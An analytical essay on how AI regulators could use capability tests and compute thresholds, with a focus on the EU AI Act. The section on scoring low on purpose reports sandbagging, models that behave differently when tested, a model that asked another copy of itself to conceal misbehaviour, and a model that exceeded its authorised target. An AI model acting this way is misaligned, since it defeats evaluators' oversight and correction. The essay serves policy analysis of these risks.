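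Coding and mathematics are among the easiest abilities to score, so tests of manipulation or help with weapons are unlikely to have fewer faults. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre drew on about 110 studies for a review of benchmark shortcomings, according to the European Commission (2025). But OpenAI and Epoch AI found these faults by checking, and a regulator could pay for the same checks before giving a test legal force. OpenAI adds that better models make faults easier to find.

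### Tests that models outgrow

Benchmarks also stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. In their October 2025 proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues describe GPQA-diamond, whose questions can each take a human expert more than half an hour, as clearly not saturated in February 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 96 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 96 percent leaves about eight wrong answers out of 198, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that some questions may be unanswerable or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Under their rule, a regulator would still keep the benchmark at that score, unless it decided that the highest achievable score is below 100 percent.

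Two of the other five benchmarks they proposed have also become outdated. They thought models might already be too capable for HumanEval by May 2025. They also included a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned four and a half months after the proposal appeared, before the first six-monthly review they had planned would have taken place.

Tests of dangerous skills can also become too easy to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a security test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 percent, according to Willison. On a harder test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 percent and Sol 30.3 percent, so ExploitGym can still measure improvement.

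A perfect score is a serious problem for the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires a comparison with the most advanced models. If three models score 97, 98 and 98 percent on a test with some faulty questions, the test can't show which is the most advanced. A perfect score is less of a problem for a law with a fixed danger level, since the model has plainly passed it.

### Scoring low on purpose

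Companies normally compete for high scores, but a threshold that brings extra duties gives some of them a reason to score low deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. A company could do this without lying by testing Astra at low reasoning effort with the Standard harness and reporting the resulting score of 17.5 percent.

Prescribed settings would prevent that trick. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also keep some test questions hidden, and could use statistical analysis or whistleblowers to detect training aimed at lowering a score. An official tester with access to the model's parameters could briefly train the model on similar questions. If its score then jumped, the model probably already had the ability.

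A model may also behave differently during a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR did not report that Sol had deliberately scored low, but concealment is a reasonable concern because OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

For this reason METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. In September, OpenAI reported results from a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Better training may well explain the improvement, but Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested,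 and we can't tell which from the score alone. METR thinks ruling out concealment requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

Car regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. The EU now requires road tests as well. The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring a model during real work, though by then people are already using it.

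### When the result arrives

A developer can plan its training compute in advance but can test a model only after some training. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, with tests on days 25, 50, 75 and 100, and a dangerous ability appears on day 55. The test on day 75 is the first that could detect it. If one person ran all six of the proposed EU benchmarks at the suggested limit of three working days each, the results would arrive around day 100. By then, the developer would have had a dangerous model for more than six weeks without any legal duty to protect it from theft.

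More frequent, automated tests would shorten the delay, but they would still tend to underestimate the finished model's capabilities, because a half-trained model has not had the later training that teaches it to reason or use tools. A model can also become more capable after the last test, as Sol did when OpenAI changed two settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

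The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by treating model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. But the chapter applies only to providers already in the systemic-risk category. If a test result puts a provider in that category, something else has to determine who must run the test and when. Planned compute or a research budget could be used for this.

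### Working with imperfect tests

Regulators in other fields often act on imperfect measurements. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, which outsiders check more rigorously. An auditor can miss a fraud, but few people think companies should stop having audits. These fields also oversee their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to set standards for AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The comparison is less helpful for setting a numerical threshold, because nobody has decades of accident data linking an AI test score to harm.

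Combining several tests can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and one positive result is enough, the chance of missing a dangerous model falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The chance of flagging a harmless one rises to about 14 percent, which is acceptable if the consequence is another test. But a poor harness or a model that hides its ability could undermine all three tests at once, and the chance of a miss could then stay close to 20 percent.

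Vanschoren therefore recommends different kinds of evidence, including red-teaming, in which experts look for ways to make a model cause harm. Because these experts can adapt their methods, they may find abilities that a fixed list of questions misses, but two teams may get different results.

Official institutes could run the tests themselves, so that providers would not control the settings. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use it to supply ready-made versions of the EU tests. The tester's legal independence also matters. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal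 oversight. A public body with a statutory right to test models and report its findings would be more independent.

### A simulated network attack

The UK institute also tests models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to take over. This is closer to the harm than a set of questions or isolated coding tasks. The model has to recover from its mistakes and carry out many steps in order, such as finding a weak computer, breaking in, stealing passwords and moving on to other machines. The test therefore measures whether the model can complete an attack, not just whether it knows how one works.

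A legal threshold should depend on how often a model completes a whole attack within a realistic budget, because an average score could make a dangerous model look safe. A model that takes over a network in one attempt out of ten has a poor average, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

A simulation is also easier than a real attack if nobody is watching the network for intruders, and success against one network design does not guarantee success against another. The test itself can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so an institute that runs one needs very good containment. A comparable test of the whole process for biological weapons would be harder to build and to justify.

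### Legal uses that current tests can support

Current evaluations are good enough to trigger a closer examination. If a model does well on a cheap test of hacking skill, a regulator can reasonably require a more thorough one. If the first result was misleading, the provider loses some time and money. Current evaluations can also support a designation under Annex XIII, because the Commission can consider the harness, evidence of cheating and other test results before it decides.

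Low scores are less trustworthy than high ones. A model that completes a simulated attack can do so under those conditions, but a failure may reflect a faulty test harness, too little reasoning effort or deliberate underperformance. A provider that disputes its model's systemic-risk classification will want to rely on low scores, but the Commission should accept them only if an independent tester has tried seriously to get higher ones.

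Restricting a model's release requires stronger evidence, such as repeated success on a test of the specific danger, and a judgement by experts who have seen the full records. OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's cyber capabilities shows that a company can act on such a judgement. A government that does the same should give its reasons and allow an appeal.

Current tests are not reliable enough for a law to impose heavy duties or a ban automatically at a particular score. If legislators want a numerical trigger anyway, they should have the regulator specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of runs and how to treat cheating. They should also allow a margin for error. For example, with a threshold of 60 percent and a margin of five points, a score between 55 and 65 would lead to a second test by an official institute, and the duties would depend on that result.

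## Whether thresholds can be kept up to date

A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years after legislators adopt it. Developers train larger models every year, so more and more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so some very capable models stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

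### How many models will exceed it

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, is the most detailed public forecast of the first trend. In April 2025 they estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals.

They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they averaged the growth in past training compute (6.3-fold) with a more detailed projection by another researcher (3.4-fold), giving the projection three times the weight. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

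Those proportions are very uneven. In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and all the models together took about 1.35 × 10^26. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for about 90 percent of the total, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the average model in this group took 2 × 10^25, the group would contain six models. They did a similar calculation for each size range and year, drawing the individual models at random. They repeated the whole forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about the largest model's share of the total.

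| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

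If the threshold depends on the largest training run so far, as in the last row, the number of newly covered models stays at about 15 a year. With a fixed threshold of 10^25, the median forecast is 32 newly covered models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted interval. This is a fairly weak test, because they had built the method using data from the same years and some of the intervals were wide. For 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the actual count was 54.

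The projection that Maldonado cites against the American threshold comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its figure of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, so they aren't independent. Epoch's projections for 2030 also vary widely, from 61 models above 10^26 if investment in the largest computing clusters levels off, to 235 if current trends continue, to 528 if investment booms.

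### What the counts include

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest entries date from mid-2025, when Kumar and Manning's median forecast implied a total of about 34. The forecast was therefore close to the count at that point, but the list can't show whether the rise continued in 2026.

Other totals can differ because there is no single way to count models. Epoch counts Llama 3.1 405B once, however many fine-tuned versions exist. It gives OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 their own entries, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing large model. But in its forecast, Epoch counts DeepSeek-R1 and the V3 model it was built on as one model. The number of models whose providers have legal duties in the EU will also differ, because some Chinese models never reach the EU market and some companies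 that modify a model become providers themselves.

Many of the compute figures are also guesses. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it. Epoch lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP using this method, but with an error of that size, the true figure could be 7 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the figure it uses elsewhere.

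Only twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* similarly puts the number of companies above the threshold at 5 to 15. A company can reuse most of its work on safety frameworks and server security for its next model, so the burden on industry should grow more slowly than the forecasts suggest. The regulator saves less work because it still has to read a new evaluation for each model.

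### The EU threshold since 2023

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data for that year, used five times that much training compute. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used fifty times the threshold.

The Commission began to discuss changing the threshold in early 2025, after DeepSeek's models attracted worldwide attention. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Out-Law, a law firm's news service, that many models had probably passed the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it, but he did not say whether the threshold should go up or down.

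By July 2025, most of the pressure was to raise the EU's threshold. The independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice asked the Commission to raise it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The existing threshold still covered all frontier models at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

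Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral AI had an obvious stake in this, since a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exempt its two models on Epoch's list, which are at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code, supported a revision and also wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a narrow one, so he presumably wanted one that providers of ordinary models could use more easily.

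The Commission planned to brief representatives of national governments at a September 2025 meeting of the European AI Board. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He added that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

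The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit scoring, amended Articles 50 and 56 of the Act but none of the articles between them. Article 51 therefore still contained the 2023 threshold when the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The threshold does not appear to have changed since.

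The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, which would help it supervise more models. However, the funding is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it isn't guaranteed. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### How the Commission could change the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission writes a draft, consults experts from the member states and normally invites public comments for four weeks. It then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can reject the act but can't rewrite it. If neither objects,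 the new threshold becomes law.

The comment and objection periods therefore take about four months, or seven with an extension, on top of drafting time. The largest training runs would grow by about two thirds in four months at the 4.6-fold annual rate Epoch AI uses. That delay is tolerable for a threshold meant as a rough filter, and it doesn't explain why the threshold stayed the same for more than a year after Regnier's statement. The more likely reasons are that the two developments he described call for opposite changes, and that the Act sets the Commission no deadline for deciding.

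California's SB 53 requires a reassessment of its definitions every year, as Maldonado notes, but the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The Legislature would have to pass another bill to replace the 10^26 threshold, and the governor could veto it. The Commission can change its threshold itself, but may put off reviewing it.

### Four kinds of threshold

The EU and California both set a compute threshold in law and assigned a government body to review it. A law could instead fix the threshold permanently, tie it to the compute used in the largest training run, or raise it on set dates.

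The table compares these designs, assuming that the largest training run in August 2025 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch's estimate for Grok 4) and that the largest run grows 4.6-fold every year after that.

| Design | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Revised by an agency, which raises it tenfold in early 2027 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
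| Relative: a tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| Scheduled: starts at 10^25 and rises 4.6-fold a year | 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 |

Suppose that in August 2027 a developer releases a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The fixed and revised thresholds would cover it, but the relative and scheduled ones would not.

A **fixed** threshold is the easiest to plan for, because developers know exactly how much compute they can use without taking on the duties it triggers. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was in the same class as GPT-4. By August 2028, on the assumptions in the table, the largest training run would use about 2,400 times as much compute, but the developer of a new 2 × 10^25 FLOP model would have the same duties as the developer of the largest one.

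An agency that revises the threshold can check which models the change would exempt. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute. Only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, would remain above a threshold of 10^26, or three with Epoch's higher figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which is too recent for the list, would probably also fall below it, although it was one of the best models when OpenAI released it. An agency that noticed this could choose 5 × 10^25 instead.

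The agency would also have to check what else depends on the threshold. For example, when a company modifies a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown, the EU limits how much compute it can use before taking on duties to a third of the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would raise that limit from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so some companies could retrain other firms' models much more heavily before they had any duties.

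A **relative** threshold lets the regulator follow the frontier without predicting it. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a new model the size of GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) would be covered. If a competitor then finished a training run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 at the next update, and an identical model released a week after that update would be exempt.

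A developer planning a run therefore couldn't be sure of its duties, because they would depend on what its competitors did in the meantime. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run. If that run had been GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's two estimates would have put the threshold at either 6.4 × 10^24 or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could get a reliable figure if the law required the biggest developers to report their totals. The law could also make the threshold less sensitive to a single very large model by covering models that are in the top five by compute when they are released, which is how Epoch AI defines frontier models in its database.

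A **scheduled** threshold restores certainty. If it starts at T(0) and rises by a factor of g each year, its value after t years is

T(t) = T(0) × g^t

With T(0) = 10^25 and g = 4.6, the threshold after two years is 10^25 × 4.6² ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could calculate the threshold for its planned release date before buying any chips. At this rate the threshold rises by about 14 percent a month, so a developer whose model was 10 percent above it could also avoid the duties by postponing release for a month.

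The schedule would fail badly if growth slowed. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold rising 4.6-fold a year would overtake it after about two years and seven months, and the law would then cover no new models. A threshold that doubled each year would take more than five and a half years to overtake it, but would cover a larger number of ordinary models in the meantime. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting an agency stop or slow the increase. The threshold would still rise by default, whereas the EU's present rules keep it fixed until officials change it.

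### Raising and lowering at the same time

All three alternatives to a fixed number make it easier to raise the threshold, which suits a law meant to examine the newest and largest models. If the law is aimed at a particular dangerous ability, however, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because models can reach that ability with less compute. Kumar and Manning similarly think relative thresholds are preferable only if a model's risk depends on how close it is to the frontier rather than on its absolute compute.

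No single threshold can serve both aims, because the levels they require diverge quickly. Suppose that a model needed 10^25 FLOP in August 2025 to give useful help with a cyberattack, and that better methods cut the compute needed for this by two-thirds each year, which is at the cautious end of the estimates. After two years, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough. A threshold that had kept pace with the largest runs over the same period would have risen to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 190 times as much.

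Lowering the threshold to follow the ability would also cover many harmless models. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 4 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, 19 exceeded 10^24 and 54 exceeded 10^23. These counts include only notable models, and the real numbers grow faster at the lower levels. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and at least 324 by May 2025, fewer than half of which were notable.

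Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would end automatic coverage of models such as GPT-5. It would make no difference to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, which are already below 10^25 by Epoch's estimates.

The Commission can designate such models one at a time, so a higher threshold would make its designation powers more important. Yet the same internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 gave the criteria for designation a lower priority. Settling the criteria first would be safer, because otherwise the Commission could release dozens of models from the presumption without a predictable way to designate the few that worry it.

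The EU could also keep the threshold at 10^25 and make it easier for ordinary models to leave the category, which would fit with Bengio's support for a rebuttal mechanism. The extra work may be manageable. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 48 more models pass 10^25 in 2028. If the providers of 40 of them asked for an exemption and each request took an official 20 working days, the total would be 800 working days, or about a year's work for four full-time staff. The Commission would still hear about every large model in advance. But providers would gain little unless the EU also relaxed the requirement to comply with all the duties while they wait for an answer.
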